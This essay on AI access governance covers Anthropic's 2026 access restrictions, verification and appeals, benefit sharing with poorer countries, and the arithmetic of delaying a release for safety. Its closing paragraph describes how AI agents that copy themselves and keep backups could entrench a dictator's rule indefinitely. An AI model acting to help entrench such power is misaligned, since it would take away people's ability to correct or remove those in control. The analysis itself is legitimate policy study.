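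Governments have intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and courts and voters can hold governments to account. But governments can also abuse the power to decide who may use a model. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and after the June order Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated his department's decision to shut the company out. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The reason might be that Anthropic refused to cooperate, as Sacks claims, or it might be a grudge, and it is impossible to tell which without published evidence.

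Legislation could limit this discretion. Two days before the order, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He wanted the government to be able to block a model based on the results, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein concludes that Congress would have to set the standards and the procedure.

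An independent body could take over testing a model more easily than choosing its users. Still, a shared body could review applicants for several companies, so a security researcher would have to prove who she is only once. But one mistaken refusal would then bar her from every frontier model instead of one. If the companies' fees paid for the body, it might also become reluctant to annoy them. Anthropic has suggested that a body with public and private members might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but this suggestion does not resolve these problems.

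Dividing the work probably makes sense. Independent testers can establish what a model can do, and legislators can specify which abilities justify a restriction. Companies can then process applications under published rules, since they already have the staff and the records. Someone outside the company should hear appeals.

### Published criteria, appeals and expiry dates

Published criteria let people prepare an application and let outsiders notice favouritism, but they can also show attackers what to forge. Anthropic's list suggests this risk is manageable, because the company asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A company can publish the evidence it wants while keeping secret which patterns it treats as suspicious.

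An appeal is valuable mainly because nearly all the people refused are innocent. The Cyber Verification Program lets people apply again after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document but does little for someone the company misjudged, because the same company decides again. A useful appeal would give the applicant the reason for the refusal, in general terms if necessary, and let a different reviewer accept other evidence. Spending an hour on each of the 20,088 refusals in the example would take about eleven full-time reviewers a year, a small expense for a company with a million applicants.

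The same protections matter when a government restricts a company. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. In June, one such remedy might have been to route all hacking requests to an older model while both sides examined the jailbreak. People who used Fable for other work, such as writing or accounting, would then have kept access during those 18 days.

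If a restriction has an expiry date, the people who imposed it must justify it again to keep it. Anthropic eased its restrictions without one. It released Mythos Preview only to chosen partners in April, and 63 days later anyone could use Fable 5 for most purposes. But the June order ended only when Commerce chose to withdraw it. If such an order lapsed after, say, two weeks unless officials showed their evidence to a judge, they could still rely on secret evidence in a short emergency, but not indefinitely.

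A company could let its restrictions on a model lapse after about six months, when a comparable open model is likely to exist, and renew them only if tests showed that no open model matched it. Access would still be unequal, because each new model would start another six months of restrictions. People without approval would stay up to six months behind approved users in the restricted fields.

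## What access should countries without leading AI developers have?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreigners, so a hospital in Berlin or Nairobi would have lost access however well it had behaved. Almost every country lacks a leading AI developer, and these countries want firmer terms than that. A UN scientific panel reported in July that 75% of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters were in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Countries without a leading developer have a fairly strong moral claim to access, but most have little bargaining power.

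### Risk, contribution and dependence

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a moral argument for sharing the benefits of AI with everyone, since everyone bears some of the risk. People in poor countries may bear more of it. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A security flaw that an AI model finds can therefore do the most damage in a country that had no say in the model's release.

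The argument supports protection more directly than access. A family living beside a chemical plant can demand safety valves, a warning siren and compensation for leaks, but not a share of the chemicals. Similarly, the strongest claims of a country exposed to AI-assisted hacking are to early warning of software flaws, help fixing them and compensation for damage. It also has a good claim to models that help defenders, so protection and access partly overlap in cybersecurity.

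Another argument is that these countries helped to make the models. Their people wrote some of the text in the training data, and many of the workers who label and moderate it live in poorer countries. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on biodiversity, offers a precedent. Under it, a company that develops a drug from a country's plants is supposed to share the benefits with that country.

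Compensating countries according to their contribution would help the wrong ones, though. Amharic makes up a tiny share of most training data, so Ethiopia would receive almost nothing, while the United States and Britain would receive a lot. The Kenyan workers' complaint is mainly about low pay and distressing work, which better wages would address more directly than a free chatbot would.

The argument from dependence has become much stronger since June. Tech Policy Press quotes the UN panel's warning that countries relying on foreign models "may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards". More access can make this worse, because a tax office that runs on a single foreign model has more to lose from a cut-off than one that still uses paper. A dependent country most needs better terms, such as a notice period, the right to move its data and a backup it can run itself.

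Some leaders also want the power to stop using a model. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for a foreign company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she added, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### Property, security and electricity

AI companies can reply that they paid for the models and can sell them to whomever they like. But property rights sometimes give way to urgent need. Around 2000, patented HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350, and trade rules let governments license such copies without the patent holder's consent. The patent holders lost little revenue in the poorest countries, because hardly anyone there could have paid the full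 price.

AI is harder to share in this way. A patent discloses how an invention works, but a closed model's weights are secret, so a government can't license a local firm to copy them. Each answer also uses chip time that the company could sell elsewhere. Lower prices for poorer countries look more realistic. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in some countries because it is profitable, though people elsewhere can disguise their location to get the lower price. Anthropic's property rights don't justify the June order, since the company wanted to keep selling.

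Security is a better reason to refuse, but its strength depends on what the country wants. A developer can close a health ministry's account in minutes if someone misuses it, but a shipment of chips is hard to retrieve. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer public versions of their models that hold back, roughly, the abilities most relevant to national security, which Dennis and colleagues thought in 2025 would be difficult. Security can also be a reason to share. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data that help them avoid satellite collisions, because debris from a crash endangers everyone's satellites.

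Others argue that poor countries need electricity and internet connections first. That is right for households without them, and Dennis and colleagues recommend funding basic digital infrastructure immediately because it has clear benefits and few risks. The argument is weaker for central banks and teaching hospitals, which already have both. AI access and infrastructure also don't always compete for the same money. For example, an AI company can lower its prices in Ghana without reducing the budget for rural power lines.

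### Models, computing, money and expertise

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Supporters may want to reduce poverty, help countries control their own technology, or win allies and customers. The best thing to share depends on which of these they want.

| What the leading country shares | What the recipient can do with it | What it may still lack | Main risks |
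|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Use strong AI at once | Connections, skills, control | Misuse, sudden withdrawal |
| Computing | Run, adapt or train models | Data, engineers | Dangerous training, diversion to others |
| Money | Buy whatever it needs most | Anything that isn't for sale | Corruption, broken promises |
| Expertise | Choose, test and adapt systems | Chips, jobs for its experts | Emigration, leaks of sensitive methods |

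Access to models produces results fastest. Subsidies could make a large difference to heavy users. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18 for a million tokens of input and a million of output, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But funding has been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million of financing to help countries buy American AI.

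Countries could also buy access to AI as a group. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market underserves. A joint buyer could negotiate lower prices and longer contracts than a country like Malawi could get alone, but it still couldn't overrule a US export restriction.

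Shared computing gives a country more independence, because local developers can decide what to run on it. The donor can provide cloud credits or physical chips. With cloud credits, the provider can check roughly what kind of job is running and stop it if someone seems to be training a dangerous model, but it can also stop any other job. Chips inside the country are harder to take back and harder to monitor. Neither credits nor chips are much use without engineers and suitable data, and Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing one resource alone may achieve little.

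Money is the most flexible thing to share. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Another would create an international fund that holds shares in AI companies. The fund would pay out more when those companies do well, which may be when AI displaces the most workers. Governments could also raise their aid budgets, but their record is discouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

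A 1 per cent levy on the $750 billion that five American companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 would raise $7.5 billion, or only about $1.10 for each person in low- and middle-income countries. That could pay for the $5-a-year mathematics tutor from Ghana for about one person in five.

Teaching people how to choose, test and adapt AI carries little risk, and the skills remain useful if a supplier withdraws. But trained people are hard to keep. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Detailed training methods are more sensitive than general skills because they could help a rival build its own frontier model. Sharing them might even lead a country to join a race it would otherwise have considered hopeless.

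A leading state can use all four to pressure other countries. Dennis and colleagues describe how it could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also let a country grow dependent on a generous programme before adding conditions. A recipient should therefore discount a promised benefit unless the donor would lose something by withdrawing it.

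### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much access matters depends on how good the alternatives are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
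|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

The variables overlap, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. A lag that seems tolerable when AI progress is slow can become serious if progress speeds up. Suppose open models stay six months behind. If the length of task that the best AI can finish doubles every year, frontier models can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is about 2.8.

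If AI progress is slow and the gap is small, countries will mostly get access without special help. A ministry that needs three years to choose, buy and install a system will still get one close to the best. Countries then gain an advantage by using AI well, so funding teachers, records and local-language data would probably do more good than subsidising accounts for frontier systems.

Fast progress with a small gap is more frightening. The same ministry would install a system that was already obsolete, and a country that depends on call centres could lose the industry before it had trained its workers for other jobs. Criminals could also get cheap, strong models. Countries would have good access but would need money for displaced workers and help with defence.

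Formal benefit sharing could help most if the gap is large but progress is slow, because a promise of access would be worth having and there would be time to negotiate it. Governments could agree on which hospitals, laboratories and security agencies get the best models, and a five-year contract would not be out of date after a year.

Chokepoint World, with fast progress and a large gap, is the worst scenario for countries without leading developers. One company or a small group has systems that nobody can easily copy, partly because it has learned to block distillation, and the US lead in chips keeps growing. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the American government to sharply limit access to the strongest models in this scenario, and they see the restrictions of June 2026 as an early version. Allies might lobby to get access for their government agencies, but the public would not have it.

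Some researchers advise these countries to gain leverage by supplying something essential to frontier AI, which would make them harder to cut off. They think this helps in almost every scenario. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies, and use AI so widely that developers depend on them as customers. However, a country that uses AI that widely may come to depend on the developers even more than they depend on it.

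Countries can also align with one of the two AI superpowers, which is one of four strategies that *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends. Alignment brings the best technology quickly, but Chatham House warns that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to accept its standards and values.

This advice is for middle powers, which the Foundation for American Innovation describes as nations with significant institutions and industry but no frontier developer. The Netherlands can bargain with ASML, and the United Arab Emirates with money and land for data centres. Malawi has nothing comparable to withhold, so its access will depend much more on other countries' generosity and on cheap open models.

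### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in the series of global AI summits to be held in a developing country. A year earlier, Dennis and colleagues had suggested that the series could become a forum for benefit sharing if many more low- and middle-income countries took part. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that one session discussed a UN-backed network for building AI capacity, to which 14 countries, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Rwanda, had nominated institutions. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN's network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions by November. Such a network can spread expertise, but it doesn't give its members any right to use a model.

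On 22 November the UN's scientific panel published a brief concluding that frontier models are not the only way for countries to build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists the options as using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. The panel said that modest language models can work well with rented computing and carefully chosen local data, and that countries should choose technology to suit the problem they want to solve. It also found that data and the rules for managing them are the most reusable investment but currently receive the least funding.

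UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN network's summary, reports that narrow AI systems for health and agriculture have already produced documented benefits. It adds that in some low-resource languages, where models tend to perform worse, people can also get around safeguards more easily. Access to a frontier model may therefore be less useful and less safe in such a language than the model's English test scores suggest. The panel recommends that countries work with native speakers to test systems for themselves.

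But AI that is good enough for a farm may not be enough for a central bank, whose defences weaken as thieves get better models. According to Xinhua's summary, the panel also said that countries taking the narrower route can sidestep many AI risks. They can avoid some risks from their own systems this way, but they can still be attacked with someone else's. Countries that adapt open models also mostly rely on Chinese ones, and Beijing may restrict their future supply.

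The day after the panel's brief came out, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, so the summit's Call to Action is not binding. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. He has also proposed a global fund for capacity-building, but its value would depend on the contributions it attracts.

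The most concrete idea at Bridgetown was for governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing through shared regional pools of chips. If the 15 members of the Caribbean Community rented 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each, they would pay $21.9 million a year, or about $1.5 million per country. The pool could run about 62 copies of GLM-5.4, at sixteen chips each, or many more copies of a small model. It would be much too small to train a frontier model, but it could serve several hospitals, universities and ministries.

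Sharing saves money when countries need the chips at different times. Caribbean countries might need them at the same time, for example when a hurricane threatens several islands, so members would have to agree in advance on who gets priority. The pool also would not make them fully independent. Tech Policy Press notes that domestic data centres often still rely on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. Running open-weight models would at least remove the reliance on OpenAI's models, and the engineers who maintain the pool would gain skills they would not learn from using an ordinary subscription.

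Mottley called for investment in local infrastructure, diverse datasets and training, and warned that inequality will grow if a few rich regions keep the capacity to develop and govern AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Her position goes further than the panel's brief because it includes a share in governance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries that attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

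### Access in exchange for safety

Leading states may give other countries more access if they get something in return. The usual model for such a deal is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

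After the treaty, nuclear weapons spread much less than people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. As with earlier reactor sharing, it is hard to know how much Article IV contributed. Its practical benefits were mostly modest. Only about thirty countries have nuclear power stations, but many more received help with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. In the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped rid Zanzibar's main island of tsetse flies by releasing males sterilized with radiation. This kind of help is similar to what the UN panel advised for narrow AI.

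The bargain also failed in several ways. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites it had declared. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India never joined, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology, so a country that had refused the conditions got much of the reward. The nuclear powers still have their weapons. Dennis and colleagues cite the treaty as a case in which useful safety restrictions created a lasting inequality that has become more contentious.

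Article IV was also vague about the most dangerous technology. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the 3–5% that most reactors use or to the roughly 90% that suits a bomb. Iran said its inalienable right covered enrichment, while its critics said it had forfeited that right by hiding facilities from inspectors. An AI agreement that promised "access" without specifying whether it meant accounts, weights or training methods would lead to the same dispute.

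Such a bargain is harder to police for software. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a file. Software also has no equivalent of the enrichment level, since attackers and defenders use the same hacking skills. However, a developer can monitor how customers use a hosted model and cut off anyone who breaks the terms on the same day. The supplier can therefore enforce the bargain much better than the nuclear treaty can be enforced, but the recipient has much less security. A reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives its owner time to settle a dispute or find another supplier, while a hosted model's user can lose access immediately.

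A reactor also stays useful for decades, whereas a supplier could quietly break an AI agreement by delaying the next model.

The nuclear and AI bargains may differ most in what recipients can offer. Several countries that signed the nuclear treaty, including West Germany and Japan, could have built a bomb, so their promise not to was valuable. Most countries could not build a frontier model even if they tried, but they can still promise to guard their data centres, report serious incidents, prosecute people who attack others with AI and refuse to host training runs that break agreed rules. These promises are most valuable from countries with large data centres or a place in the chip supply chain, which already have some leverage. A conditional bargain could therefore leave out the countries that most need access.

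*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed treaty that relies on penalties as well. States share AI technology to attract members, and a state must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to gain certification itself. These trade restrictions would put the same pressure on a government that wanted to shelter reckless developers and on a poor country that wanted to comply but had no one qualified to run the tests. Such conditions are fair only if someone pays for the work needed to meet them.

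Buyers can impose conditions too. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept agreed security principles before entering a market. The European Union is a large enough market to insist on this. Barbados is too small to do so alone, but its kill switch would be more realistic as a standard clause in contracts for the whole Caribbean, or for every country that joins a common buyer.

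States could make the promise of access more credible by copying the IAEA's uranium bank. Since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for member states that lose their supply for political reasons. An AI reserve might be a copy of a closed model kept in a neutral country, ready to serve a country's hospitals and emergency services if the supplier cut them off without showing that the country had broken the agreement. The host would have to protect the weights from theft, and the American government would be unlikely to allow a model like Mythos 5 to go there, though it might agree to a model that was a year old. As long as open models are only about six months behind closed ones, a country would do better to keep an open model running on a regional computing pool. A reserve of closed models would become worthwhile only if the gap grew to well over a year.

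## Which goal should give way when access and safety conflict?

Access and safety do not always conflict. A more accurate classifier, for example, makes a model both safer and easier to share. They conflict when a developer or government must either release a model now or hold it back while people look for faults, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. One rule for such cases is to always put safety first. Another is to weigh each gain in safety against the loss of access, and a third is to put safety first only when the risk exceeds a stated level. Some people would instead solve alignment first and distribute AI's benefits afterwards.

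### Why alignment does not settle who benefits

Solving alignment would not end the conflict, because an aligned system does what somebody intends and people intend different things. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also covers its effects on everyone else. A landlord's AI agent that gets the highest rent his tenants can bear is directly aligned. Better training would not help the tenants, who need rent laws, a rival landlord or a good agent of their own.

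Even if a system is aligned with "humanity," someone still has to decide how to combine people's conflicting wishes, and who gets to use the chips when there aren't enough for everyone.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) treat distribution as a requirement in its own right. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's policies, whatever their politics. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from each starting point instead of one destination. People who disagree about how much equality matters may still have reason to change their policies in the same direction.

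They group the things a good policy should achieve under efficiency, allocation, population (which concerns digital minds) and process. AI safety comes under efficiency, next to rapid progress, because both affect how much there will be to share. Allocation has three requirements:

- Universal benefit means that everyone exposed to the risk gets some of the gains.
- Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, means meeting every widely acceptable need that would take only a minute fraction of total resources.
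- Continuity means enough stability to keep wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated or reshuffled.

The second requirement matters most if AI makes the world extremely rich. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its annual output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. In that world, whether the owners of AI shared anything at all would matter far more than whether they shared 1% or 10%. This supports a guaranteed minimum much more strongly than it supports equal shares.

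They have a separate argument about power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. A cash payment alone would not give them that control.

The framework does not rank its requirements. Its "conditional stabilization" requirement may call for intensive surveillance or the strict suppression of a dangerous technology if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. These measures could conflict directly with spreading power widely. A plan that keeps everyone safe but leaves most people with nothing clearly fails on allocation, but the framework does not specify how much risk to accept to avoid that outcome.

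### Safety always first

The argument for giving safety strict priority over access is that a large enough catastrophe would leave no one to use AI. Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle is a more general version, on which anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or something that makes the future roughly as bad. On this view, waiting a few months for a better model matters very little by comparison.

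The problem with giving safety strict priority over access is that it can justify any restriction, however little it helps. It would require reserving AI for ten people if that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives a less extreme example, in which a world government could reduce the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to zero but would lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If civilisation's survival without that government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Creating the government would be the better choice only if it removed more than five percentage points of risk, but giving strict priority to reducing extinction risk favours it anyway.

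The essay summarises *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), in which Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that strict priority makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They think many lie in between, for instance because groups with better and worse values may each end up with a share of the world's resources.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against Maxipok* replies that most changes with predictable lasting effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves. If so, putting safety first also means trying to prevent permanent domination by a few people. But then strict priority for safety gives no clear answer when a restriction makes an AI disaster less likely and a dictatorship more likely. Officials would have to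 compare the probabilities, which strict priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What is a three-month delay worth?

Suppose a developer could hold a model back for three months to improve its safeguards. The delay would cost users $30 billion in lost benefits, perhaps $10 a month for each of a billion people. The harm everyone fears would cost $1 trillion. If Δ*p* is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of that harm, it pays when

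Δ*p* × $1 trillion > $30 billion

or when Δ*p* is more than 0.03. The delay therefore has to lower the probability by more than three percentage points. If the risk starts at 10%, three months of work must bring it below 7%. If it starts at 2%, the delay is not worth its cost even if it removes the risk completely.

The value of a delay depends less on the size of the risk than on what the developer does with the time. A model with a 40% chance of causing the harm may be too dangerous to release, but a three-month delay achieves little if nobody makes it safer in the meantime. The cost of delay also includes lost protection. If the public model would have helped defenders prevent $10 billion of other damage, the delay costs $40 billion and has to lower the risk by more than four points to be worthwhile. Giving defenders early access would recover some of that protection.

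The main objection to weighing access against safety is that nobody knows the probabilities. Estimates of misuse can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If the delay might lower the risk by anything from 0.1 to 10 points, its net value could be anywhere from a loss of $29 billion to a gain of $70 billion. The calculation still narrows the argument, because people who disagree about how dangerous a model is may agree on whether three months of work could lower the risk by three points. If they can't agree on that either, they can't settle the matter by calculation.

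The answer also depends on which interests people count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 minus 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally gamble on risks of a few per cent.

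The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, he often finds that the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. If he is right, a delay just before release improves safety more than an equally long delay earlier in development.

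In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a reply to critics under the paper's LessWrong version, someone who appears to be Bostrom says he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered. That viewpoint leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out, so it is a poor basis for policy on its own.

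### When the poorest pay for the delay

The $30 billion total gives equal weight to a dollar lost by a farmer in Malawi and a dollar lost by a banker in London. A common correction assumes that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income, so it counts three times as much for someone on a third of the average income. If the whole loss falls on people that poor, it counts as $90 billion, and the delay has to lower the risk by more than nine percentage points to be worthwhile. However, the same correction also applies to the harm that the delay is meant to prevent.

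| Who bears the cost of the delay | Who would suffer the harm | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| People on average incomes | People on average incomes | 3 points |
| People on a third of the average | People on average incomes | 9 points |
| People on a third of the average | People on a third of the average | 3 points |
| People on average incomes | People on a third of the average | 1 point |

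The last row probably best describes the most expensive models. Few poor people use them, and poor countries have far fewer teams to deal with the attacks they make possible. The second row fits a product such as a cheap diagnostic tool that rural clinics are waiting for. Concern for the poor can therefore favour speed or caution, depending on the product.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours developing superintelligence sooner. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong, and many of them can't wait until it is safer. But he leaves aside how the benefits would be divided between countries. An early cure doesn't help a dying woman if it never reaches her village, so this argument for speed is weaker the less certain it is that people like her will have access.

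Sometimes the best answer is to delay and compensate the people who lose from the delay. Suppose the delay lowers the risk by five points, which is worth $50 billion to people on average incomes, while the poorest lose $30 billion. If the poorest people's loss is given three times the weight, it outweighs the gain. But if the people who gain protection pay them the $30 billion, the poorest lose nothing and the others are still $20 billion better off. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "Risk Compensation Principle" for people exposed to danger by other people's activities. It seems just as fair to compensate people who lose out because of other people's caution. Governments rarely make such payments across borders, though, and a delay that depends on compensation nobody will pay should count as failing the test.

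### When the harm cannot be undone

A delay is easier to justify if the developer could not limit the damage after release. Suppose a company that hosts its own model could withdraw it as soon as problems appeared, limiting the harm to $100 billion. A delay costing $30 billion would then have to lower the probability of harm by more than 30 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the company published the weights, it could not recall them, and the harm could reach the full $1 trillion. The delay would then need to lower the probability by only a little more than three points. A three-month delay might therefore be justified for a downloadable model but not for the same model offered as a hosted service.

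Some harms also continue year after year. A loss of $1 trillion every year forever would equal a loss of about $33 trillion today at a 3% annual discount rate. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the probability by just 0.09 percentage points.

Dollar figures mean little for extinction, but the comparison can be made in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or some 15.5 million in three months. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved all of them, a three-month delay would save more of the people now alive, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points (15.5 million divided by a world population of 8.3 billion). A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7.5 points. Counting future generations would make both thresholds much lower. When the possible harm is irreversible,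 weighing access against safety therefore comes much closer to giving safety strict priority, but the length of the delay still matters.

Lost access can be irreversible too, so a developer may be wrong to assume that it can always wait now and release later. A patient who dies during a delay does not benefit when it ends. A pause could also do lasting harm. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, and that pausing too early might make people unwilling to accept another pause when they need one.

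### Stopping at a stated level of risk

A threshold rule avoids most of these calculations. Officials or developers set a limit in advance, withhold any model that exceeds it and release the rest. Customers know what to expect, and quiet exceptions for favoured buyers are harder to make. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings work partly this way, since a higher rating calls for stronger safeguards.

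Any fixed limit will produce some odd decisions. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of the $1 trillion harm, and a three-month delay would bring a model's risk from 1.1% down to 0.9%. The rule would be too strict about this model, because it requires a delay that costs $30 billion to prevent $2 billion of expected harm. It would also be too lax about the industry as a whole, because ten different models could each pass at 0.9%, and if their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes the harm is 8.6%.

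Nobody can measure an AI system's risk very precisely. In one of his models, Bostrom imagines tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If the risk stays the same throughout, a system with a 10% risk has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row. One with a 20% risk has a 33% chance, so a company that wanted to release it would have a fair chance of getting it through the tests.

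The people who know enough to set a limit usually have an interest in where it is set. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, point out that the leading developers know most about what their models can do but could also use safety arguments to restrict competition. They also decide how much of outside test results becomes public. A company might want a generous limit for its own hosted model and a strict one for a competitor's open weights. Governments also have interests, particularly when their armies are customers.

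Asawa and Gonzalez want permanently funded public-interest institutions with the money and expertise to do frontier research, so that policymakers can get advice from people who don't work for the developers. They compare this to medicine, where companies develop drugs but do not approve them alone. They say they stayed in academia while many colleagues left for industry, and researchers like them might well work at such institutions or receive money from them. That conflict of interest is much smaller than a developer's, but no group of experts is entirely neutral. To guard against bias, whoever sets the limit should publish it before anyone knows which models it will affect, and apply it to every model with the same abilities.

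### Alignment first, distribution later

Making AI safe first and sharing it later has some appeal. Giving everyone access to a system that nobody can control mostly spreads the danger, and if AI later makes the world far richer, giving away a share of the wealth will be a much smaller sacrifice. If the economy grew to fifty times its current size, 1% of it would be worth fifty times as much as 1% of today's. Even if a promise to share that 1% had only a one in ten chance of being kept, it would be worth five times as much on average as receiving 1% now.

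But there would also be a 90% chance of getting nothing. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that developing countries probably cannot justify setting distribution aside for a promise of future abundance. Without representation now, they could miss both the early benefits and the decisions about how to govern AI later.

Early inequality may also become permanent before the second stage begins. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways advanced AI could concentrate wealth and power. If machines replace most workers, more income goes to the owners of capital, who have always been a narrower group than wage earners. Capital is also easier to pass on to children than skills are. Rulers who no longer need other people's cooperation could keep more of the country's output for themselves.

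In the past such advantages have tended to erode, partly because rulers die and their successors change course. Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence could prevent this. Digital agents can copy themselves, keep backups in many places and compare themselves with earlier versions to check that their goals haven't changed, so they could enforce a constitution or a dictator's orders indefinitely. Even a temporary advantage could be enough, because a dictator who is secure for ten years could use that time to find ways of staying in power for another twenty, and by then he might have the AI that makes his rule permanent.

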